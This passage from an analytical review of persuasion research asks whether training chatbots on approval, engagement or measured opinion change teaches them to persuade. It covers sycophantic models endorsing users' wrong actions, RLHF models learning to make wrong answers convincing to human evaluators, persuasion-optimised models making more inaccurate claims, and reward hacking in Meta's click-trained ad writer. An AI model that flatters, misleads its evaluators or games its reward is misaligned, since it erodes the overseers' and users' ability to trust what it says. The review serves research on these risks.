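The effect on X appeared only when researchers turned the algorithm on, whereas the Meta experiment only tested turning Meta's algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. After several weeks with the algorithm, users who were new to it were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of similar users who had never switched to the algorithm. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use keeps the accounts it led them to follow, so much of its influence may remain.

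If so, the null result at Meta is weak evidence about whether the algorithm influenced people when they first used it. But the evidence for lasting influence is indirect, because the X experiment did not turn the algorithm on for some people and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older than the rest and used X more for news. Adjusting for such traits did not change the results, but these people may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as having a stronger wish to control what they see.

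The studies also measured different outcomes. Many people's party loyalty and dislike of the other party are long-standing and firm, while their opinions on a current investigation or a distant war may shift after a few weeks of posts. That would explain why X's algorithm changed views on the news but not affective polarisation. The browser extension did change affective polarisation in only a week, probably because it specifically moved posts that express hostility. Changing the whole feed has many effects at once, and some may cancel each other out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed had more untrustworthy content but less incivility.

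X in 2023 also had more political conversation than Facebook in 2020, and a different owner. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences. They compared complete feeds, so they cannot tell how much of the shift came from ranking by engagement rather than from other choices in X's design. None of these experiments tested whether a recommender had learned to change people because the change makes them click more. The field evidence supports the weaker claim that a feed selected partly for engagement can change some opinions as a side effect.

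### Selecting messages and writing them

A recommender can only show what somebody has already made. Suppose a shopkeeper opposes a new bypass because she fears losing passing trade. If every article in favour of the bypass is about noise and traffic, no ranking of those articles will address her concern. A language model could ask why she objects, write a reply about shops like hers and then respond to her next objection. It could also learn her views from a single question, whereas the simulated news recommender used about a quarter of its session to work out a reader's politics.

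Recommenders also have advantages over chatbots. Millions of people may see the same video, so a platform can measure their reactions directly, whereas most chatbot replies are new and a developer has to rely on a reward model's estimate. A feed can also deliver messages from friends, celebrities and activists whom the user already trusts, and the X experiment suggests that following such accounts prolongs the feed's influence. A chatbot's only source is itself, although daily users may come to trust it in much the same way.

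The shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a chatbot trained on engagement could do. Recommender systems and chatbots may also merge. Once language models write the posts that a feed selects from, as they already write some advertisements, a platform can generate messages it lacks and use clicks to decide what to write next.

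## Whether training for approval teaches a model to change beliefs

A feed trained partly on engagement can shift some opinions even if nobody chose the direction. A chatbot trained on approval might do the same, and the training might also make it better at arguing for whatever position its owner picks. Training for approval doesn't reward these two abilities equally.

Strengthening what a person already believes, making a wrong answer look right, and directed persuasion are different skills. Suppose a tenant's boiler has broken. If she believes that her landlord must repair it within a day, a chatbot can agree with her and leave her more certain. If she doesn't know the deadline, it can quote a wrong one from an invented clause, and she may believe it. Or the landlord may run the chatbot and instruct it to persuade her to wait until next month.

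Approval directly rewards agreement and convincing answers. The tenant likes to hear that she is right, and she will give an invented clause the same thumbs-up as a real one if she can't tell them apart. Approval rewards directed persuasion only incidentally. The landlord wants her to wait, but she rates the chatbot, and she will probably mark it down for telling her to spend a month in the cold. She might still approve if the argument was good enough that she was glad to have heard it.

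### Strengthening what people already believe

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 per cent more often on average. The 48 per cent appears to mean percentage points, since The Decoder reports that individual models were 38 to 55 points above the human rate. If so, the average model endorsed about 87 per cent of actions. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be wrong, and endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful, deceptive or illegal acts.

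These rates leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests received a clear verdict, so a request for advice does not have an 87 per cent chance of approval. The human answers also came from a narrow group, professional advice columnists and people whose Reddit replies were popular, according to the preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

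The researchers then tested the effect of endorsement on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit post whose writer other users had blamed, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions in it. In another experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after endorsement than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

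| Outcome | Imagined dilemma (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

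Participants who imagined a dilemma also wrote a message to the other person in it. About 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after an endorsing one. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show which of the two kinds of reply changed people's views. Endorsement may have made people surer of themselves, or disapproval may have led them to give up a view they already held. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval. If disapproval caused most of the difference, the results mainly show that a chatbot can persuade people they were wrong and that people like it less for doing so. The live chats also concerned minor and ambiguous conflicts, which the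 researchers chose partly so that opinions could change. Firmer beliefs might have shifted less.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, tested firmer beliefs, on four political topics, in three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* reports that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. A thumbs-up probably records enjoyment better than a change of attitude, so training on it could favour validation over the persuasive facts. But a long agreeable answer will usually include facts on the user's side as well.

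Agreement can make people more certain even if they reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or getting shorter, and being likely to hear yes either way. Suppose a woman is 60 per cent sure that films are getting longer. She assumes that the chatbot confirms 80 per cent of true hunches and 30 per cent of false ones. After it agrees, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives her a new level of confidence:

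0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80 per cent

If she asks a second chatbot and it also agrees, her confidence rises to 91 per cent. But if chatbots confirm true and false hunches equally often, their agreement is not evidence, and she should have stayed at 60 per cent. Her arithmetic was right, but she wrongly assumed that the chatbots were impartial. Many people may make this mistake. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the endorsing and disapproving advisers as equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026).

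In the same way, a friend who starts out 60 per cent sure that films are getting shorter would become 91 per cent sure. Agreement therefore pushes people further in the direction they already lean. This could divide a population, but it would be little use to a campaign that wanted everyone to hold the same opinion, because its opponents would become more certain too.

### What disagreement costs in approval

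Directed persuasion often requires a chatbot to tell people that they are wrong, and the live chats give a rough idea of how much this lowers its ratings. Users scored the endorsing chatbot 0.46 points higher for quality than the disapproving one. The margin of error suggests that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random user of the endorsing chatbot would give a higher score than a random user of the disapproving one about 59 per cent of the time.

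Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 59 per cent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. With that gap, ideal training at β = 4 would raise the share of replies in which a model endorses the user from 50 to 81 per cent. This is only an illustration, since each participant rated one chatbot and might have judged differently if they had seen both side by side.

The downside also depends on what the developer asks people to rate. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a post on a Korean blog that discloses its use of AI in writing, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart with 438 people. Each participant discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again.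 Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed answers. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

A developer who asked "Did you learn something?" might therefore reward the challenging chatbot, while one who counted return visits would reward the validating one. But feeling that one has learned something is only a reaction in the moment, and Hall and Hart did not test whether people went on to make better decisions. Participants' longer answers may mean only that they were defending themselves. Each participant had only one conversation, and a challenging chatbot may gain or lose favour over months of use.

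Combining approval with another reward could teach more persuasion than approval alone. A chatbot rewarded only for being liked can avoid disagreement altogether. If the developer also rewards accuracy, the chatbot has to correct people and still be liked, so training favours tactful corrections that people accept. This tact is valuable in a doctor or a teacher, but it would also help a chatbot argue for a false position if its owner later asked it to.

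### Making a wrong answer look right

Raters who can't check an answer have to judge it by how convincing it seems. Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters accept, and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. The model's approval rate is

c × a + (1 − c) × w

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and raters accept 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, so approval is 60 per cent. Increasing the share of correct answers from 50 to 60 per cent would raise approval by 4 points. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 50 per cent of them, would raise it by 5 points. On harder questions, where only a fifth of the answers are correct, the same increase in convincingness would raise approval by 8 points, while the same increase in accuracy would still raise it by 4. Once raters accept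 wrong answers as often as correct ones, greater accuracy does not raise approval.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that after models were trained with RLHF, human evaluators approved of more of their answers and accepted more of the wrong ones. The tasks were answering questions and writing programs, so the researchers could check whether each verdict was right.

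They also trained models with a perfect reward, given only when an answer to a question was correct or a program passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not improve the models' explanations, which evaluators generally found unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Giving correct answers and convincing evaluators were thus partly separate skills, and training improved the one it rewarded, as the argument's first premise would predict.

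The experiment is now two years old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. Developers can also avoid part of the problem by using verifiable rewards, though not for most personal or political advice. Nobody chose the false answers that the evaluators accepted, and a model can get better at making its own mistakes convincing without getting better at promoting a particular claim.

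People also accept many wrong answers from chatbots whether or not training on approval has made the answers more convincing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did, even when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. They were correct about a third as often as people without the AI, and nearly twice as confident.

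Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes led participants to seek and follow the AI's advice less, answer more accurately and decline to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without the AI. A developer could give paid raters the same incentive by including questions with known answers and paying a bonus for spotting the mistakes. Ordinary users have no such incentive when they press a thumbs-up button. The experiments show how readily people accept a fluent wrong answer, but they don't measure how much approval training adds to this because they did not compare models with different training.

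### An experiment on directed persuasion

Testing whether approval teaches directed persuasion requires models that differ only in their training on approval. Each model must then argue for an assigned position with real people whose opinions the researchers measure. The existing studies each cover part of this:

- Han and colleagues trained copies of one model with different weights on hearts, but counted hearts and did not measure opinions.
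- Cheng and colleagues measured beliefs, but set their chatbot to endorse or disapprove and did not train it on ratings.
- Wen and colleagues trained models on approval and tested them on people, but those people were checking answers and had no opinion of their own to defend.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness, but neither was the version OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Versions of a commercial model can also differ in many ways besides their training on ratings. None of these results shows whether training for approval is enough on its own to teach a model to change beliefs.

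A detailed explanation, a confident tone and a reply to the obvious doubt all help a wrong answer win approval. They would also help change someone's mind about taxes, so training for approval may teach a model to change beliefs. But it may also teach the model to give way as soon as someone objects, which would make it bad at persuading people.

An owner could probably override much of that habit with an instruction. Lee describes a study in which De La Rosa and Madisetti tested eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with deluded users. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced their endorsement of delusions by 73.8 per cent. No real people took part, and a model that stops agreeing is not necessarily good at persuading. The experiment should therefore test both what an approval-trained model does by default and what it can do when told to persuade.

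The researchers would start with an open model that has learned from example conversations but not from ratings, and train three copies of it.

| Model | Reward during training | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | How well the model persuades already |
| Approval model | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and nothing else | Whether approval adds anything |
| Shuffled model | The same ratings, reassigned to replies at random | Whether any further training would have had the same effect |
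| Persuasion model | Measured change towards an assigned position | How much a direct reward can teach |

All three copies should move about equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, so that none has been optimised much more than the others. The conversations used to train the approval model should not touch on the test topics, or the model might just learn which political arguments its users like.

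Each participant would rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and then talk with one of the models for about nine minutes. The model would argue for or against the statement at random. Participants would rate their agreement again right afterwards and a month later. A control group would discuss something unrelated. In a second version, the models would discuss the statement without being told to persuade, which would show whether approval training shifts opinions on its own.

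Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two models takes about 900 conversations with each, if opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for where people started. The researchers also need to know whether the gain differs between people who began on the model's side and people who began against it. Detecting a 2-point difference between those groups takes four times as many conversations, or 3,600 for each model. At $4.29 a conversation, based on Prolific's minimum pay and fees, testing the four models would cost about $62,000, which many laboratories could afford. That excludes training, the unrelated conversations, the uninstructed version and the follow-up.

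If the approval model moved opponents further than both the starting model and the shuffled model did, approval training would have taught it directed persuasion. If it did better only with people who already leaned toward its position, it would have learned to strengthen existing beliefs. If it moved opponents less than the starting model did, approval training would have made it less persuasive, at least over a single conversation. The researchers should also record how often each model dropped its assigned position, because a model that does so may still be able to argue for it.

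### Whether trust won by flattery can be used later

Training for approval could also lead to influence in a way that wouldn't show up in a single conversation. Kokotajlo imagined companies that first optimise chatbots for engagement and later retrain them to push chosen beliefs. In this scenario, training for approval only has to make the chatbot an adviser that people trust, because the later retraining can teach it which beliefs to promote.

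Flattery seems to earn some trust. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement raised people's trust in the adviser's ability and integrity by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. People also act on chatbots' advice. Lee cites a South Korean survey in which 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental-health or personal counselling. Of those, 17.8 per cent said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. But the survey doesn't show whether the advice changed their minds or confirmed what they already wanted to do.

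It is less clear that more trust means more influence. In one of the imagined-dilemma experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The human label raised moral trust by 1.09 points, more than endorsement did in any of the three experiments. Yet the label did not detectably change how much endorsement affected people's judgement of themselves or their willingness to make amends, and neither did a warm, humanlike style. If a larger gain in trust added no detectable influence, the smaller gain from endorsement may not add much.

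That comparison has an important weakness, because people hardly need to trust an adviser who tells them they were right. Trust may matter more when the message is unwelcome. Endorsement also had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a reputation for objectivity may help a persuader more than being liked.

Flattery may not earn a chatbot a reputation for objectivity, or the chatbot may lose that reputation as soon as it disagrees. In discussions of personal conflicts, people rated the endorsing and disapproving advisers as equally objective. PsyPost reports that in political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as biased. If an owner made a flattering chatbot argue against its users' opinions, the chatbot might therefore lose much of its reputation within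 one conversation.

Rare disagreement could also be unusually convincing. Suppose a flattering chatbot objects to 5 per cent of good plans and 15 per cent of bad ones, while a blunter one objects to 30 per cent of good plans and 60 per cent of bad ones. An objection from the flattering chatbot should triple the odds that the plan is bad, while one from the blunter chatbot should only double them. Someone who has heard months of praise may take a single warning very seriously. A chatbot's owner could exploit this by having it agree about nearly everything and object only on the subject the owner cares about.

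Flattery could help a persuader even if it didn't make each message more effective, since people who enjoy a chatbot give its owner more chances to reach them. In the live chats, endorsement raised the stated intention to return by about 13 per cent, but this is a questionnaire score and doesn't mean 13 per cent more visits. Chai's results are better evidence that selecting replies for engagement can bring people back, though they don't show that flattery was the reason.

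An experiment could separate the effect of trust from that of repeated contact. For a month, some participants would use a flattering chatbot for everyday matters, and others would use an equally helpful but franker one. The researchers would pay both groups to have the same number of conversations. Everyone would then read the same argument against one of their political opinions, half of each group from the chatbot they knew and half from an unfamiliar one. If flattery builds trust that makes people easier to persuade, the familiar chatbot's advantage over the unfamiliar one should be larger in the group that used the flattering chatbot.

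## Measured attitude change as a reward

Instead of relying on approval to teach a chatbot to persuade, a developer can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation and use the change as the score. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, and *Science* published the results in December 2025. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports nearly 77,000 participants and 91,000 conversations. Many people took part in more than one experiment, so the number of individuals was 42,357.

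### From a conversation to a score

Each participant got a policy at random, such as cutting Britain's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They said on scales from 0 to 100 whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They then talked with a language model for 2 to 10 turns and answered the same questions again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

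The researchers instructed the model to increase support for the policy, including among people who already agreed with it, and not to reveal this goal. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as dogs or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final opinions, adjusted for their initial opinions. An effect of 9 percentage points (pp) means that people who discussed the policy ended up 9 points more favourable to it than similar people in the control group.

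The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off at every turn and trained the reward model to predict the person's final opinion from the unfinished text. With this many conversations, the reward model can learn which kinds of reply tend to come before large changes in opinion.

The researchers also trained the reward model to predict whether the participant gave the latest reply a thumbs-up, what they would write next, and how much they enjoyed the conversation, learned from it and felt understood. These extra tasks were meant to stop the model from memorising chance patterns in the data. The researchers didn't report results without them, so it is unclear whether training it to predict approval made it better at predicting persuasion.

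In the later experiments, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The first experiment ended on 12 January 2025 and the second began on 7 March, so the researchers turned the data into a working system in less than eight weeks. At the earlier estimate of $4.29 per conversation, the data would have cost about $240,000.

### What selection and imitation achieved

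The table gives each model's persuasive effect in percentage points, with ordinary replies and with replies that the reward model selected.

| Model | Experiment | Ordinary replies | Selected replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Second | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Second | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Second | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
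| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Second | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Third | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Third | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Selection helped the two open models most, with an average gain of 2.32 percentage points (pp). The small Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 to 9 pp, an increase of 51 per cent, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That may be true, but their small model relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose among 12 drafts at every turn. Someone working on a laptop would need a much smaller reward model, which the study did not test.

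The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate the chatbots in 9,270 conversations where people had changed their opinions more than their starting opinions and backgrounds would predict. This added only 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Imitation probably failed because most of the conversations that looked successful were lucky. The published margins of error imply that individual results varied by about 15 points around the prediction. If the conversations' true persuasiveness varied by only 2 points, the top quarter would beat the prediction by about 19 points on average, but only about 0.3 of a point would come from better persuasion. The rest would be chance, for example because the person already had doubts about the policy. A reward model is less affected by this noise because it learns from the failures as well as the successes.

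Commercial models gained less from selection. They gained an average of 0.80 pp in the third experiment and nothing in the second, or 0.63 pp with the two combined. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. If 12 drafts make the same argument in slightly different words, the best will hardly beat the average. Adding more drafts helps only a little. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average about 15 per cent further above the mean than the best of 12.

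All the drafts for a given reply also followed the same instruction about strategy. The reward model could select the best of 12 stories, for example, but could not select statistics instead, even if they would have worked better. The researchers therefore think their results understate what this method can do.

### Larger models and newer versions

Larger models were also more persuasive. Across all models, each tenfold increase in pre-training computation went with a gain of 1.59 percentage points. The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training. Size had no clear effect among companies' own models, which differ in many other ways.

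In the second experiment, the large Llama model was 1.7 pp more persuasive than the small one and took about fifty times as much computation to pre-train. Selecting the small model's replies with a reward fitted to people's opinions had a larger effect, making it 3.0 pp more persuasive.

The largest difference between models that seem to be the same size was between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped to run the study, emphasises that this exceeds the 3.19 pp gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. But the 3.50 pp figure includes conversations in which the reward model selected the replies. Without them the gap is 3.15 pp, which is roughly equal to the predicted gain and still more than twice what selection added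 to any of the commercial models.

OpenAI had changed the model's post-training in those seven months, but outsiders don't know how. The newer version comes from the same weeks as the one that OpenAI restored after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which New York Times reporters considered sycophantic. Flattery doesn't explain the newer version's persuasiveness well, because its lead over the older version was greatest when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, and it then made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Training on approval could have encouraged it to make so many claims if raters preferred long and detailed answers, but so could many other kinds of training.

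### Why facts persuaded and accuracy fell

In each conversation, the model's instructions included one of eight approaches, chosen at random. The table compares seven of them with the eighth, which told the model only to be as persuasive as possible.

| Instruction | Change in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 |
| Argue as in a debate | +1.26 |
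| Say that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 |

The most effective instruction also produced the most information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. They conclude that the amount of information is a key source of the models' persuasive power, and estimate that it explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

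The number of claims explains much less of the reward model's gain. Selection added 1.15 claims to the average Llama conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. This estimate is rough because the figure per claim comes from comparing instructions. But the reward model presumably also favoured something else, such as claims that answered the participant's own objection, and the study doesn't identify what.

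Tailoring the argument to the person gave only a minor advantage in these short political conversations, although simulations by Williams and colleagues had suggested that rewards from users could teach a chatbot to single out vulnerable people. Giving the models details such as a person's initial opinion and their reasons for it increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 pp on average. For Llama models, the increase was about 0.9 pp when the reward model also had these details, along with the person's age, education and politics.

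Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. Selecting Llama's replies by predicted persuasion lowered the accurate share by 2.2 percentage points. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its accurate share from 78 to 62 per cent. Overall, that version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor.

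This could mean that false claims are more persuasive, perhaps because a model can invent whatever figure suits its argument. The evidence points the other way:

- When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but its persuasive effect did not rise. If anything, it fell slightly.
- Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive. In the third experiment they were slightly less so.
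- Imitation training raised the accurate share by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a model making many claims eventually runs out of facts it can state reliably and starts making claims it is less likely to get right. On this account, the reward favours long lists of claims, and the errors are a side effect. If so, a developer could discard inaccurate drafts before the reward model chooses one, with little loss of persuasiveness. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the instruction to invent information produced only a few more inaccurate claims and so was a weak test of lying. A reward based only on opinions also doesn't penalise errors that participants don't notice.

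The researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the chatbot, its instructions and its training. These had an average effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the policy, the effect was 26.1 points, so these chatbots did more than make people surer of what they already thought, which is what critics of sycophancy worry about. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims in these conversations, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

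### How selection differs from reinforcement learning

The reward model only selected among the chatbots' replies (best-of-N selection) and never changed their weights. Imitation did change the weights, but it trained the models to copy examples and did not reward them for new replies. The gain of 2.32 pp therefore does not measure what reinforcement learning on attitude change would achieve.

Reinforcement learning could go further than choosing the best of 12 drafts, which can make a particular reply at most 12 times as likely. With that limit, an argument the model would use once in a million replies stays very rare. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, and over many rounds it can make such an argument common. The trained chatbot would also need less compute per reply, since it would no longer have to write 12 drafts.

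It could also go wrong more easily, because the chatbot's replies will change during training and become unlike those in the 56,283 conversations. The chatbot could then learn to exploit the reward model's errors unless the developer kept paying for new conversations with people.

### What the survey answers measure

The participants were paid volunteers from Prolific and did not represent the British population. The results for model size hardly changed when the researchers weighted the answers to match the census for age, sex and education, so this may matter less than it seems. But weighting can't correct for the effect of being in a study, where people may read an argument more carefully than they usually would.

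Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers or the chatbot wanted. They answered the same questions before and after nine minutes of one-sided argument, so the study's purpose was easy to guess. The control group doesn't correct for this, because people who talked about dogs feel no pressure to change their minds about taxes. When two persuasive chatbots are compared, both groups feel similar pressure, so the gain of 2.32 pp from selection is probably more reliable than the total effect of 9 or 10 pp. But survey answers don't separate politeness from persuasion, so a reward model fitted to them may give higher scores to replies that make people feel they ought to agree.

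A follow-up a month after the first experiment gives some idea of how much of the attitude change was real. It covered conversations with GPT-4o on two sets of topics, and a 200-word message written by the same model that people read without a conversation.

| What people received | Effect immediately (pp) | Effect after a month (pp) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation on one of 10 policies | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
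| Conversation on one of about 700 policies | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Written message on one of the 10 policies | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

An effect of 3 or 4 pp after a month is hard to explain by politeness alone, so the conversations seem to have changed some opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the written message, but that figure describes only the immediate effect, and the advantage had almost disappeared a month later.

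This weakens the case for immediate attitude change as a reward. The follow-up was done before the reward model existed, so the study doesn't show how long the gain from selection lasted. About 0.9 pp would remain after a month if the gain faded at the same rate as the conversations' total effect, but almost nothing would remain if it faded like the advantage of conversation over the message. A developer could reward lasting change instead, but would have to wait a month for each result. Detecting a gain of 0.9 pp would also take more than six times as many conversations as detecting one of 2.32 pp.

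The argument's second premise, that human reactions provide a quick and cheap score for social influence, is therefore only partly true. Surveys quickly measure what people say just after a conversation, which is related to what they think a month later. It is not yet clear that increasing the immediate effect also increases the later one.

Outside a study, a chatbot would also have to keep people's attention. Participants received a fixed fee and could have stopped after two turns, but they averaged seven, which suggests that many found the conversations interesting. But both the researchers and the UK AI Security Institute doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions full of facts. A company could add an engagement signal to the reward, though persuading people and keeping them engaged might conflict. In the second experiment, 4.1 per cent of participants dropped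 out when the reward model selected the commercial models' replies, compared with 2.8 per cent when it did not. The third experiment found no clear difference.

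## Clicks, purchases and donations as rewards

A polite survey respondent can report a change of mind that never happened. A developer can avoid this problem by rewarding what people do instead of what they say. If a woman gives £10 to a flood appeal after talking with a charity's chatbot, a program can confirm the payment in the charity's accounts without asking for anyone's opinion. Jiang and colleagues, who trained Meta's ad-writing model on clicks, place such rewards between human ratings and the automatic checks used for mathematics and code.

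The payment doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, because the woman may have opened the chat intending to give. It also doesn't show that the chatbot was honest, for example when it said that the appeal would close that night. She may also regret the gift when she sees her bank statement. A developer could check these things with a control group, a fact-checker and a follow-up survey, but would lose much of the speed and low cost that made the payment attractive as a reward.

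A company can most easily tell whether a message caused a click, purchase or donation by showing different messages to similar groups of people. Each group then includes a similar share of people who would have acted anyway, so the company can compare the groups to see how the messages' effects differ. Advertising platforms make such comparisons all the time.

### How Meta trained an ad writer on clicks

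Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The tool's early models learned by imitating curated rewrites of ads. Jiang and colleagues took an improved imitation model with 7 billion parameters, trained it further on clicks and called the result AdLlama.

For the reward, they chose the model fitted to pairs of human-written ads over one that predicted each ad's click rate directly, which was worse at ranking similar texts. They then trained the ad writer to maximise

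average reward − β × KL − α × length

Here β weights the penalty for moving away from the imitation model, and α weights the penalty for length. Meta added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. If α were 0.01 per text fragment, fifty extra fragments would be worth adding only if they raised the reward by more than 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an increase of 0.5 would raise an even chance of getting more clicks than a rival text to 62 per cent.

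The penalties did not prevent reward hacking. The reward, which was based on recorded behaviour, kept rising, but after enough training steps the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Meta therefore selected a copy of the model from before this happened, using a second reward model fitted to different data and a small set of human preferences.

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to use either AdLlama or the imitation model. Click rates were 6.7 per cent higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.0296). The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from less than 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Because the test compared two AI models, it doesn't show whether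 AdLlama writes better ads than the advertisers do.

### What the advertisers' choices change

Meta's test compared advertisers rather than individual texts. An advertiser could ignore the suggestions, edit them or run up to five variations of an ad. The 6.7 per cent gain therefore covers all the new ads that these advertisers created to prompt some action, including any they wrote without help. If half of the views went to ads with AI wording, and that wording caused the whole gain, those ads must have improved by about 13 per cent.

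Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, which may have inflated the gain. They averaged 19.9, compared with 16.8 for the others, although the number of ads hardly differed. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so a wider choice can raise the click rate even if the average text is no better. If the click rates of an ad's variations had a standard deviation of 10 per cent of their average, and Meta always found the best one, going from three variations to four would raise the click rate by about 1.7 per cent. The increase with AdLlama was proportionally smaller than going from three to four, so a wider choice probably explains only a small part of the gain.

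Advertisers also filtered AdLlama's suggestions. A bookseller would probably reject a line that promised a discount she doesn't offer, even if it would attract clicks. The test therefore provides little evidence of what AdLlama would write if it published ads without anyone's approval. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward could combine the click rate with the chance that an advertiser selects the text.

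### From views to purchases

The worked example in the table shows why Meta settled for clicks even though most of these advertisers want sales. It takes a million views of each model's ads, applies the click rates from Meta's test, and assumes that 2 per cent of people who click then buy.

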